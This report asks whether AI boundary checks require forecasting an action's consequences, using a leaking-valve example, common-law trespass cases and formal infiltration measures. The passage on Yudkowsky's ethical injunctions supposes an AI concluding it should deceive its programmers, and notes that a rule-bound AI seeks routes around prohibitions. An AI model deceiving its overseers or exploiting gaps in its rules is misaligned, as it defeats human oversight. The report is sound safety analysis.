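# Whether checking for boundary crossings requires predicting an action's consequences

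## What is a boundary check, and why is it expected to be cheap?

A boundary check is a test a system runs before allowing an action, to see whether the action would break into something that belongs to someone else, such as their body, home or mind, without their agreement. Some AI safety researchers have proposed such checks to stop very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. The main alternative is consequence scoring, which predicts an action's results, rates how good they are, and allows the action if the rating is high enough. Although a boundary check looks like much less work, it may not be, because an action can break into someone's home slowly, from a distance, and without touching anything of theirs at the time.

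In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "boundary" to mean whatever layer separates a living system, physically or mentally, from its environment. Examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, and a national border. The layer has to exist in the world, not only in the opinion of the system behind it, so an arbitrary social rule doesn't count. Other writers call such a layer a "membrane".

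Boundaries have ordinary openings. People take in speech through their ears, and a network takes in traffic on the ports its owner has opened. A crossing is an influence that gets inside by some other route, with or without permission. A violation is a crossing that the boundary's holder did not consent to. A surgeon who cuts a patient's skin crosses a boundary, but doesn't violate it if the patient agreed to the operation. In Critch's example, Alex would like to hug his boss in a culture where people don't touch each other without permission, so he has to ask first. A machine's boundary check is likewise useful only before the crossing happens.

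Suppose an AI controller has to decide whether to let a factory open a valve. Opening it affects nobody at first, but three days later solvent from the valve seeps through the ground into a family's well. The family owns the well and nobody asked them, so opening the valve was a violation. To foresee this, the controller needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict how the world responds to an action. It also needs a long enough horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts. With a horizon of two days, even a controller with a perfect model of the groundwater would miss the violation and open the valve.

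### The trouble with scoring consequences

A controller that scores consequences also has to track the solvent, but it must predict much more, including what the factory earns from the batch, who keeps a job because of it, how ill the family gets, and what the town does when it finds out. It has to weigh these outcomes against each other, then compare them with what would happen if it left the valve shut or opened it next week.

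*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to show how fast such work can grow. To be sure of the best salad, a diner has to rate every combination of ingredients, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each score above nine out of ten and still taste revolting together. There are $2^n - 1$ combinations of $n$ ingredients, so 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to rate at one per second. If ingredients didn't affect each other's taste, the diner could rate each one separately and take everything above some threshold, and a thousand ingredients would need only a thousand ratings. The 34-year figure assumes that the taste of one salad gives no clue to the taste of the next, which makes the task harder than most real choices. Still, each new ingredient doubles the work, and actions combine in much the same way as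 ingredients.

If a controller can't finish scoring in time, its designers have to decide what happens to the unfinished cases. Letting them through means the check gives no protection in those cases, while refusing them may block most of what people wanted the controller for. Stenseke mentions a self-driving ambulance as a system that has to decide quickly, and a refusal in that setting can kill a patient just as a mistake can.

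### What a boundary rule seems to save

A controller with a boundary rule needs no theory of what makes a life or a world good. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without finding out what it prefers. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has a plan for safe AI that relies on boundaries. In a comment reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he called the goal of defending them "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as the goal of teaching an AI human values.

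The list of protected things is also short. According to a summary of Dalrymple's plan in the same compilation, the rule would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Someone scoring consequences would have to count cancer deaths too.

The short list leaves out some serious harms. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries*, a reader asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body would pierce their membrane. Dalrymple answered that it almost surely would not, and that the plan therefore needs some separate positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food. Dalrymple also said that keeping a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't count. These answers would be hard to accept as a full account of safety, and Dalrymple doesn't offer them as one. Whether and when a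 crossing happens also depends on where someone draws the boundary. If it is drawn at the skin, the solvent crosses nothing until a member of the family drinks it, whereas a boundary around the family's property is crossed when the solvent enters the well. This report uses the property boundary from here on.

A boundary check is expected to be fast mainly because a boundary rule seems to apply to the act alone. A controller could apparently test rules such as "don't enter the house", "don't touch the person" and "don't log in to the network" by checking only what it is about to do. The check would then resemble the diner's quick method of giving each ingredient one rating. But that method can also put sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, because it ignores how ingredients combine. Similarly, a valve that is harmless by itself can be harmful above a particular aquifer. Using a rule also doesn't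 guarantee a fast decision. Stenseke examined both rule-based and outcome-based ethics and found that general rules run into intractable problems of their own.

### The case for simple prohibitions

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, makes an older and more general argument for this hope in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He imagines an AI whose programmers haven't finished its goals. If this AI concludes that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with its goals. He therefore suggests a rule that the AI shuts itself down whenever it reaches that conclusion. It doesn't first recalculate whether shutting down is a good idea, because it would be using the same faulty goals to decide.

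The programmers can write this rule without knowing what the right goals are. Replying to readers soon afterwards, Yudkowsky gave the premise behind it, that people can describe an error condition more simply than the decision system that produces the error. He added that prohibitions work better when they are negative and close to the level of action. "Avoid destroying the world" fails this test because an AI following it would have to do anything it thought would help. "Don't enter without permission" looks far more promising.

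Yudkowsky made his premise conditional on the programmers having direct access to the AI's own representation of its decisions. In his example, an AI intends to have someone tortured, and that intention would be recognisable inside the system even if a person watching from outside couldn't tell where its actions were leading. The shutdown rule therefore tests the AI's reasoning, whereas a boundary check tests what happens in the world. The factory controller's reasoning contains no intention to poison anybody, so an engineer who read all of it would find only a plan to open a valve.

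So the premise holds for the well, since "solvent in the family's well" describes an error and is far simpler than any theory of how to run a good factory. But a simple description of the error doesn't make it any easier to find out whether this valve leads to it.

One of Yudkowsky's readers also worried that a prohibition may be simpler than the whole system and still be too complicated for people to get right. An AI with goals of its own will also keep looking for routes that don't trigger the prohibition, since that is part of planning under a rule. Often everyone wants it to find such routes, but sometimes it will find one that its programmers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A boundary rule has the same weakness, and slow, indirect crossings are an obvious place to look for a gap.

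### The night-watchman proposal

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025), who works on aligning AI, considers what the leading powers should do if they can build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that reliably follows its instructions while the world is close to war. Neyman proposes that they build an ASI to keep the peace and deliberately give it few duties. The model is the night-watchman state that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a government protects people from violence and theft, preserves its monopoly on force so that it can keep protecting them, and otherwise leaves them alone.

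Neyman's watchman works between countries. It stops invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, and the building of any comparably powerful AI that could take away its ability to protect the world. National governments still handle one-off murders. Neyman thinks that the United States and China could both agree to the watchman because it would keep the peace at a dangerous time. It also wouldn't decide who should get what, so Neyman hopes that building it would leave the larger choices about the future open. This advantage of leaving valuation out is unrelated to computing time. But by the end of the proposal, the watchman's duties have grown to include blocking early claims to large parts of space and preventing extortion in negotiations.

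One reader objected that ideas like "preventing the initiation of violence" are hard to make rigorous. The reader asked whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence, and whether the watchman would step in if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman had foreseen some of this. He expects that the powers might have to write in an exception for Taiwan, and he suggests a process for unclear cases, perhaps a panel of people or an AI that simulates what such a panel would agree on. That is a sensible way to settle who decides, but it is far from a rule that a machine can apply with little computation by looking at the act.

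The watchman would also have to forecast. In Neyman's illustration, it sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns Russia off, so it has to distinguish invasion preparations from a military exercise before any soldier reaches the border. It would also audit other AIs to make sure they won't do what it would want to prevent. Some of this forecasting is needed only because the watchman guards boundaries against everybody. A controller that checks only its own actions wouldn't have to predict what Russia will do, but it would still have to predict what the solvent will do.

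### Two costs

The claim that boundary checks are cheap runs two costs together. One is prediction, working out what will happen. The other is valuation, judging how good it is. Write $s$ for a possible course of events up to the horizon, and $P(s \mid a)$ for the probability of that course if the controller takes action $a$. Consequence scoring then gives the action

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

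where $U(s)$ is a number for how good that course of events is, all things considered. A boundary check that takes delayed effects into account computes

$$\text{risk}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is 1 if the action causes a violation in that course of events and 0 if it doesn't. The controller refuses when the risk is above some limit. $U$ covers everything anyone might care about, and $V$ is a yes or a no. But $P$ is in both lines.

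*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) formally compares ethical rules for planning software and shows the same split. The planner has a list of possible actions, a description of what each one changes, and numbers for how good or bad each action and each resulting fact is. The paper defines several tests for whether a plan is permissible. Under the deontological test, the planner rejects a plan if any of its actions has a negative number, which it can check without predicting anything. Under the utilitarian test, it works out the plan's final state, adds up the numbers for all the facts in that state, and accepts the plan only if no other reachable state has a higher total.

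Their do-no-harm test is the closest of these to a boundary check. The planner works out the final state and identifies the bad facts in it. It then replays the plan with each possible subset of its actions removed. If a bad fact disappears in any replay, the plan caused it, and the planner rejects the plan. The test requires only a list of which facts are bad, not a measure of how bad they are.

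In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, in which case it will kill one. With the values Lindner and colleagues chose, pulling the lever totals +4 and doing nothing totals −4, so the utilitarian test requires pulling it. The do-no-harm test forbids pulling it because the one man would otherwise have lived, and the test doesn't count the five people saved. The planner needs to know where the trolley goes to apply either test, so Lindner and colleagues class do-no-harm principles as consequentialist.

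The same tests can be applied to the valve. The deontological test permits opening it, because opening a valve is not wrong in itself, and the family's water is contaminated. The utilitarian test could go either way, depending on the value of the batch and the factory's alternatives. Under the do-no-harm test, the controller runs its world model once with the valve open and once with it shut. It refuses to open the valve because solvent reaches the well only in the first run. That is the right answer, but it depends on a three-day forecast of the groundwater.

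A boundary rule may therefore spare the controller from valuing outcomes but not from predicting them. The controller would no longer have to decide how much production is worth a family's drinking water, but it would still have to predict where the water under the factory goes. It could ignore any part of the future that has no bearing on anyone's boundary, such as the price of solvent next month, which might reduce the amount of prediction by a lot or a little.

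## Can a crossing be recognised from the act alone?

The boundary check that takes the least computation is a contact test, in which a controller examines only an act and its immediate physical effect. The controller needs an accurate map of the boundaries but has to predict only a second or two ahead, long enough to tell where a moving arm or a thrown object will end up. A contact test reduces the horizon in the risk formula above to a single step.

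English and American judges applied something very like this test for centuries. To sue over an injury, a person had to choose a writ, a standard form that opened the lawsuit and fixed what the person had to prove. The writ of trespass covered injuries that the defendant inflicted directly and by force. The writ of trespass on the case, usually shortened to "case", covered injuries that followed indirectly from what the defendant had done. Anyone who chose the wrong writ could lose an otherwise good claim, so lawyers argued over the difference at length. Their arguments are a good record of attempts to sort injuries by looking at the act.

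### The log in the road

Putney's *Popular Law Library Vol4 Torts, Damages, Domestic Relations* gives the usual illustration of a man who throws a log into a road. If the log hits someone as it falls, the victim can sue in trespass. If someone stumbles over it after it comes to rest, the victim has to bring a different action, called case. The throw may be the same both times. A test for contact at the moment of the throw would catch the first injury but miss the second, which may happen after the thrower has left.

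In *Jordan v. Wyatt* (1847), a Virginia case, Judge Baldwin described a landowner whose ditch or dam floods a neighbour's land or cuts off its stream. If the works extend onto the neighbour's land, the neighbour can sue in trespass and claim for the water damage as well. If they stay on the landowner's side, the damage is only consequential. Opening the factory's valve is like the second situation because it touches nothing outside the factory, so a contact test would let the controller open it.

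Victims could still sue the second landowner, or the man whose log tripped someone, but under a writ with different requirements. Contact determined which set of rules applied, and there was always a set for injuries without contact. A controller that tested only for contact would have no rules for those injuries.

### The squib

Quimbee's *Scott v. Shepherd* summarises the most famous case on the distinction. On 28 October 1770, Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small packet of burning gunpowder, into a crowded market in Somerset. It landed on Yates's gingerbread stall. A bystander named Willis grabbed it and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates's goods. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who also threw it away. It then struck Scott in the face and exploded, putting out one of his eyes.

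Scott sued Shepherd in trespass and the jury found for Scott. In 1773 the judges had to decide whether trespass was the right writ, since two other people had thrown the squib after Shepherd did.

Justice Blackstone thought that Shepherd hadn't committed a trespass against Scott. Trespass required an immediate injury, and Shepherd's act was over once the squib lay on Yates's stall. The squib could still do harm, but so could a stone that has broken a window and now lies on the floor, and whoever throws the stone again commits a new act. Willis and Ryal had each used their own judgment in throwing the squib again. Blackstone also worried about where liability would stop. If a man tosses a football into the street and a hundred people kick it about before it breaks a shop window, the shopkeeper surely can't sue the first man in trespass. In Blackstone's view, Scott could probably have brought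 an action on the case against Shepherd, but Ryal had committed the trespass.

Chief Justice De Grey accepted Blackstone's principles but not "his application" of them. He too asked whether the injury was Shepherd's direct and immediate act, and held that it was. In his view, everything after the first throw continued the original force until the squib burst. Willis and Ryal were trying to save themselves, so they weren't acting freely and didn't interrupt that force. He also held that "immediate" didn't have to mean instantaneous, citing an old writ against someone who maliciously released a head of water, which flowed down and swamped another person's pond. He thought the writ showed that a connected chain of effects was enough.

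Justice Nares reached the same result on a broader principle. He held that because throwing squibs was unlawful, the thrower had to answer for the consequences, whether immediate or not. De Grey expressly declined to rely on unlawfulness, since a lawful act can also be a trespass. Justice Gould also found for Scott, who therefore won.

De Grey and Blackstone applied the same rule to the same facts and reached opposite answers because they disagreed about when Shepherd's throw ended. Studying the throw more closely would not have settled this. If a controller ends the act where Blackstone did, it has to predict only where the squib first lands, but it will miss the injury to Scott. If it ends the act where De Grey did, the check covers that injury, but the controller has to predict what frightened people in a crowded market will do with a burning squib, even though the rule still refers only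 to the "immediate" act.

### Where does an act end?

Judge Baldwin tried to settle the distinction between immediate and consequential injuries in *Jordan v. Wyatt*. He said an injury is immediate if it happens while the act is in progress and consequential if it happens after the act is complete, regardless of how long the act takes, how far it reaches or what the person intended.

Baldwin heard a case in which a landowner had burned rubbish on his own land and the fire had spread to another man's wood and destroyed it. He ruled that this was a trespass because the whole fire was a single act, however far from the wood the landowner had lit it. Nobody could divide the fire into "imaginary parcels" and treat some as consequences of the others.

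This is a sensible way to think about fire, but it is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's own example of the dam. Water backing up behind a dam is as continuous as a fire spreading through stubble, yet he called the flood consequential. Pollution from solvent seeping through soil could be classed as either immediate or consequential. If the controller's act is turning the valve, the act is complete when the valve stops moving, and the pollution of the well is consequential. If the act is releasing solvent, it continues for as long as the solvent spreads, and the pollution is immediate. Baldwin's definition gives the controller no way to choose between these descriptions, and under the second, the controller must forecast how the groundwater will move before it can determine what its own act touches.

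Other judges had trouble too. In *Carleton v. Cate* (1875), before the Supreme Court of New Hampshire, the defendant had left logs on a man's land, blocking the way to his house for three months. Justice Ladd had read a large number of cases, starting with the squib case, and admitted that they had not convinced him the line was always easy to draw. Although the logs were on the man's land, Ladd was inclined to let him bring an action on the case for the obstruction.

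Some later distinctions look physically arbitrary. Thomson Reuters' *Intentional Invasion of Land*, a chapter from a torts textbook, reports that pouring water straight onto someone's land is trespass, while discharging it elsewhere so that it flows there is case. Many American courts held that a blasting company trespassed if it sent rocks onto a neighbour's land, but that shaking the neighbour's ground was at most a nuisance, a separate wrong concerning the use and enjoyment of land. The chapter nevertheless defends the blasting rule because nuisance, unlike trespass, allows for reasonable use, so a wider law of trespass would restrict too much of what people do on their own land. A controller couldn't discover this policy reason by measuring rocks and vibrations.

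### Invisible particles

The Supreme Court of Oregon probably made the most ambitious attempt to stretch the idea of contact in *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959). An aluminium plant near Troutdale emitted about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, as gases and particles too small to see. Some settled on the Martins' farm and made the grazing and water unfit for their cattle. The trial court awarded them $91,500 for damage between August 1951 and January 1956.

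The company argued that it had committed a nuisance at most, because trespass required a direct invasion and settling fumes didn't count as one. A good deal of money depended on the distinction, since the Martins could claim for only two years of damage in nuisance but for the whole period in trespass.

The judges disagreed. They preferred to consider an object's energy or force rather than its size, and they defined trespass to include intrusions by invisible matter and even by energy. They also held that the fluoride's arrival was direct and that only the damage to the farm was consequential, so they didn't have to decide whether Oregon still distinguished direct from indirect invasions.

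Calling fluoride's landing on a farm "direct" keeps the language of a contact test but loses most of what made the test easy to apply. When fluoride leaves a chimney, its immediate effect is some extra gas above the company's own roof. It reaches a farm only if the wind carries it there. A controller at the plant would need a model of the weather to predict that, and calling the landing "direct" afterwards wouldn't have helped.

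### What the defendant knew

Other courts openly dropped the requirement of directness. In *Rushing v. Hooper-McDonald, Inc* (1974), a man who leased a fish pond testified that the company uphill had emptied asphalt on seven occasions. The asphalt ran down onto the neighbouring tract and into a stream, which carried it to the pond, where it killed fish. These facts are close to those of the factory's valve. Alabama's highest court held that a trespass doesn't have to be inflicted directly on another person's land.

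If contact isn't necessary, courts need something else to connect the act to the entry. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American law, bases the connection on what the person knew. Someone who causes a thing to enter another's land is liable if he acts knowing that the entry is substantially certain to result, whether or not he wants it. Similarly, the law treats a man who fires into a dense crowd as intending to hit someone, even if he hopes to hit nobody.

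In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Co.* (1985), the Supreme Court of Washington applied this rule to a copper smelter whose smoke contained arsenic and cadmium. The Bradleys lived about four miles away on Vashon Island. The company had known since 1905 that the wind sometimes blew particles over the island, and the judges concluded that it had the intent required for trespass.

An English judge had treated the wind differently in 1466, in the case of a man who cut his thorn hedge, let the thorns fall onto his neighbour's land and went in to fetch them. In the report reprinted by the Ames Foundation, Justice Choke remarked that the man could lawfully have fetched the thorns if the wind had blown them over, because their falling would not then have been his act. In the smelter case, by contrast, the company's knowledge of the wind connected it to the entry.

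This kind of knowledge is a forecast that somebody has already made. The smelter's owners had eighty years of experience, whereas a controller opening a valve for the first time has only its world model. If it has never modelled the groundwater, it doesn't know that solvent will reach the well, and the Restatement's rule won't stop it. The rule also leaves out crossings that are merely likely. A controller that gave the solvent a one-in-three chance of reaching the well could open the valve without intending a trespass, so its designers would need another limit for such risks.

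When courts accepted indirect entries as trespass, some also started asking how much harm the entry did. According to ELR's *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co*, a summary of a later Alabama ruling, a landowner needn't prove any actual damage from a direct invasion, but must prove substantial damage from an indirect one. ELR's *Bradley v. American Smelting & Ref. Co* (1986) reports that the Bradleys lost in federal court because they had shown no actual damage, even though metal levels in their soil were above normal. The Supreme Court of Oregon also acknowledged that trespass involves some weighing of interests, though less than nuisance does. Extending the rule beyond contact therefore brought back some valuation as well as prediction. A controller that copied these courts would have to decide whether a crossing was bad enough to count.

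### What anyone should have foreseen

The law of negligence covers people who didn't know what their act would do but should have. An early example is *Mitchell v. Allestry* (1676, also reprinted by the Ames Foundation), in which a coachman was breaking in two wild mares in a busy London square when they ran over Mary Mitchell. The judges held that it was the defendant's fault to bring a wild horse to a place where "mischief might probably be done" because of the crowd. A legal treatise of about 1750 advised a plaintiff in a similar case to prove that the act would probably cause the injury, for instance by showing that many people were nearby, though its author doubted that such proof was strictly necessary.

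Mid-nineteenth-century reforms ended most fights over writs. *Trespass or Negligence?* (Fridman, 1971) describes how English judges later abandoned the old division for personal injuries. In *Letang v. Cooper* (1964), a driver had run over a woman, and Lord Denning said that courts should ask whether an injury was intentional or unintentional, instead of direct or consequential. If it was unintentional, the victim had to prove a lack of reasonable care. But Fridman found that courts in Canada and elsewhere in the Commonwealth had largely kept the old division, and with it the contact test. He saw some good reasons for keeping the division.

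Courts also moved away from directness on the related question of which harms a careless person has to pay for. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers loading a ship dropped a plank into the hold, causing a spark that started a fire. An English court held their employer liable for all the direct consequences of the carelessness, even those nobody could have foreseen. Judges later replaced that rule in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* with one based on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

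Under a foreseeability rule, a factory can't escape liability for the well by declining to study the ground if a careful operator would have studied it. The rule requires a forecast, which closes the gap that the knowledge rule left. The forecast may also have to account for how careful other people will be. In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, a man who rode into an obstruction in a Derby street lost his claim because he had been riding as fast as his horse could go. Justice Bayley thought the rider would have seen the obstruction if he had used ordinary care. To predict whether a log in the road will hurt someone, a controller has to predict how people will ride. It also has to know what ordinary care requires of riders to predict whether a court would blame the log's owner.

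### Judging beforehand

Judges usually decide a case after the injury has happened. By 1773 everyone knew that the squib had reached Scott, and the only question was how to describe its path. In the fluoride case, the evidence conflicted over whether the plant had caused the damage, but the court was still tracing a known injury back to its source. A judge who forbids an act in advance, by injunction, has to predict its consequences, much as a controller would.

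Some very strict rules are easy to apply in hindsight. The Supreme Court of Oregon held that once there was a trespass, it didn't matter whether the company releasing the fumes had been careless or entirely free from fault. A judge can enforce such a rule without asking what anyone could have predicted, but the company can obey it only by working out beforehand where its fumes will go. *Jordan v. Wyatt* quotes an older ruling that a man who makes a fire "must see that it did no harm". The judge in that ruling didn't have to predict the harm because he expected the man to do so. A controller deciding whether to open a valve must likewise predict what will happen.

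The forecast can sometimes be rough. Justice Nares said that the natural and probable result of throwing the squib was injury "to somebody", and Shepherd could have known that without foreseeing the parts Willis, Ryal or Scott would play. Anyone who knows what a squib is and can see a crowd can make that prediction, but nobody could predict the polluted well just by looking at the valve.

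## What do the formal definitions of a boundary ask a checker to compute?

Judges struggled with indirect injuries partly because they had to decide when an act ends. AI safety researchers have proposed definitions of a crossing that avoid that question. Critch measures how much information gets into a system by irregular routes. Dalrymple asks whether an action makes someone harder to predict with a model that assumes their boundary is intact. Neither definition requires contact, so both can cover solvent that takes three days to reach a well. But a controller can't apply either one to a slow crossing without forecasting the action's effects.

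### Infiltration

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. $V$ is the inside of a living system, which he calls its viscera. $P$ is the passive part of its boundary, which the surroundings mostly control, and $A$ is the active part, which the inside mostly controls. $E$, the environment, is everything else. For a person, $V$ includes organs and thoughts, $P$ includes the light reaching the eyes, and $A$ includes the movements of the hands and mouth.

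If the boundary is perfect, the environment influences the inside only through $P$, and the inside influences the environment only through $A$. Together $P$ and $A$ then form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent for anyone who knows their values. Real boundaries leak, so Critch requires only an approximate separation. His name for the inward leak is infiltration:

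$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

The $I$ stands for conditional mutual information. Suppose an observer knows a person's inner state, current action and everything reaching their senses, and wants to predict their next inner state and action. $I$ measures how many bits of uncertainty the observer would lose by also learning the state of the environment. If the person is listening to a friend, this is zero, because the friend's words are already in $P$. If radiation is passing through the person's skull, knowing about it would improve the prediction, so the infiltration is above zero. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for all time steps into one, and Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum.

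Critch wrote the formula to define living systems, not as a test for a machine to run. Turning it into a boundary check would require the division into four parts, a rule for how the world changes from one step to the next, and a probability for every possible history. Critch's variables together describe "literally everything in the world", which no controller can store, so a practical check would have to use a much coarser model.

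### A worked example

Suppose that each part of the world is a single bit, and hold $P$, $A$ and the current inside $V_t$ constant. The environment $E_t$ is the result of a fair coin toss. With probability $q$, the environment overwrites the inside, so that $V_{t+1}$ equals $E_t$. Otherwise the inside takes the result of its own separate coin toss. The two bits then match with probability $q + (1-q)/2$, or $(1+q)/2$, and the leak is

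$$I = 1 - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+q}{2}\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Chance of overwriting, $q$ | Leak in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 1 |

The leak grows slowly at first, so a controller that ignored anything under 0.05 bits would accept an environment that overwrites the inside one time in five. The figure also doesn't measure harm. The infiltration would be the same whether the overwritten bit determined if a fence post is damp or if somebody lives. The controller therefore doesn't have to assign values to outcomes, but a sensible limit is hard to choose.

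Suppose that an act today has no effect for ten steps and then opens the leak fully for the next ten. Over the twenty steps, the average infiltration is 0.5 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. A discounted average, in which each step counts for 80% of the one before, is only about 0.1 bits, so the choice of $\operatorname{Agg}$ determines how much weight slow crossings get. Under any choice, the infiltration on the day of the act is zero, as it is with the factory's valve, and the controller can get a nonzero figure only by forecasting the later steps.

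### Which histories count?

Mutual information depends on how much the variables vary. Suppose $q = 1$, so the environment always overwrites the inside, but $E$ is 1 in every history. An observer gains no information from $E$ because its value never changes, so the infiltration is zero even though the environment controls the inside completely.

By this measure, a well that is certain to be contaminated has no leak. Let $E$ be 1 if solvent arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If solvent arrives in one history out of a hundred, the leak is about 0.08 bits. If it arrives in half of them, the leak is 1 bit, and if it arrives in all of them, the leak is zero. A controller minimising infiltration would therefore have a reason to poison the well for certain instead of leaving it to chance. Real solvent would vary in amount and timing, so the measured leak would rarely be exactly zero, but a steady flow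 would still count for less than an erratic one.

The answer therefore depends on the chosen distribution over histories. There may be one correct distribution for the real world, but in a simulated world someone has to decide which dangers to include and how common they are. Lenia, for example, is an artificial world of soft, gliding blobs. If a blob is alone in an empty world, almost any line drawn through that world has very little infiltration, because nothing is happening that could get in. If the histories also contain bullets and food shortages, a line has little infiltration only if it surrounds something that can cope with them.

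The usual remedy is to model the mechanisms that produce the histories and ask what would happen if somebody intervened in them. Ay and Polani proposed such a measure, called information flow, in 2008. They set the possible cause at random while holding chosen background variables fixed, then measure how much can be learned about the cause from the effect, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains. In the example where $E$ was always 1, an experimenter who set $E$ by tossing a coin would find the full 1-bit leak. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) adds that measuring only the direct influence requires holding enough other variables fixed to block the indirect routes. For a boundary, those variables would include $P$.

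LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show that if the thing affected has two states and responds without randomness, the interventional measure reduces to changing the cause and seeing whether the effect changes. For the valve, the controller already makes this comparison under Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test.

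A longer record of what normally happens can't replace the intervention. Doubrovinski (2026) proved this in *Individuality from information and intervention* with a pair of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by a fixed rule. Each cell holds two bits. The first bits form the same pattern in two distant places, and the second bits are all zero. One rule leaves every cell unchanged, while the other keeps the first bits in place and moves each cell's second bit one cell to the right at each step. Since the second bits are all zero, moving them changes nothing, and both rules produce identical histories forever.

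But if someone alters the second bits in the left-hand pattern, the moving rule carries the alteration to the right-hand pattern after a delay that depends only on the distance between them, while the other rule never does. A controller could observe this world for a million steps without being able to determine whether a disturbance on the left would reach the right, and it would need that information before allowing one.

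Doubrovinski also gives a test for whether two regions are separate. An experimenter replaces the contents of one region, runs the rule forward, and measures how much the other region's later state indicates about the replacement. The regions count as separate if it indicates almost nothing for at least three quarters of the possible replacements. A region of 100 two-state cells has about $10^{30}$ possible replacements, so a controller would have to sample them or find a shortcut in the rule. Each trial is a forecast, and most are of situations that will never arise. Using interventions therefore improves the definition but requires more of the world model than a single prediction would.

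### Boundaries that move

The family moves around while its well stays in one place. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, argues that this kind of movement defeats the attempt to define an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. Demski credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in the field.

In a model with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. Suppose a cat is sitting beside a road and will run left or right depending on what it hears. A blanket drawn around both possible paths will contain empty air whichever way the cat goes, and one drawn around neither will lose the cat as soon as it runs. No fixed set of variables will contain all of the cat and nothing else whichever way it runs. Finding out which way it ran doesn't help, because a blanket is a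 property of the model before anyone fills in the values. One could instead build a model with a variable for "the cat, wherever it is", but whoever built it would already have worked out which part of the world was the cat.

John Wentworth, who also works on theories of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside independent of the outside once its value is known, not just a set of places in the model. Demski took this to allow quantities such as the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it, wherever the skin is. He marked his post as no longer endorsed and noted that the argument had wrongly assumed a tidy relation between blankets and a causal model.

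Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea leaves out something about where the agent is. Demski thought the looser definition had a drawback. Critch needs to distinguish incoming from outgoing influences, and a quantity with no clear place in a causal model may not support that distinction. One commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, with rules for translating interventions between them. Dalrymple's definition works roughly this way.

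So the objection shows that a controller needs more than a description of a moving thing's boundary, not that moving things lack boundaries. "The surface of this person's skin" is a good description, but it doesn't specify where the skin will be on Tuesday. A controller that plans to swing a crane on Tuesday has to predict who will be standing underneath. For slow actions, it must forecast both the influence and the thing that the influence might enter.

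### Are blankets in the world or in the model?

Markov blankets owe much of their fame to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle treats anything with a blanket as though it were making inferences about its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that this confuses a feature of a model with a feature of the world. Judea Pearl introduced the blanket as a tool for identifying which variables in a statistical model can safely be ignored. Friston's followers use the same word for a physical boundary between an organism and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues call these Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and they think Friston blankets need metaphysical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

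The criticism was aimed at Friston, but some of it applies to boundary checks too. Critch insists that a boundary exists in the world and isn't just somebody's opinion. He can fairly answer that infiltration depends on how the complete state of the world evolves, which is a fact about the world. But a controller has only a model of the world, never its complete state, so two controllers with different models could put the same person's boundary in different places and disagree about whether an action crosses it.

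The philosopher Kathryn Nave is even more sceptical. In her commentary on that article, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), she argues that organisms differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries, so a stable blanket isn't a feature of an organism. Someone could accept this and still use blankets as approximations over short periods. The approximation gets worse as the horizon gets longer, which is a problem for a controller trying to predict slow crossings.

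### Algorithms that look for boundaries

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that makes the problem of moving blankets more tractable. The algorithm takes a recording of many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings. An element can't move from the environment to the inside of an object without first being part of the boundary.

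Finding Markov blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, so no known method is fast in every case. Beck and Ramstead avoid an exhaustive search by looking for the simplest description that fits the recording. They trained their algorithm on 200 simulated flames travelling along fuses, and it usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. On some runs it selected the burned part of the fuse instead, though that description fitted the data less well.

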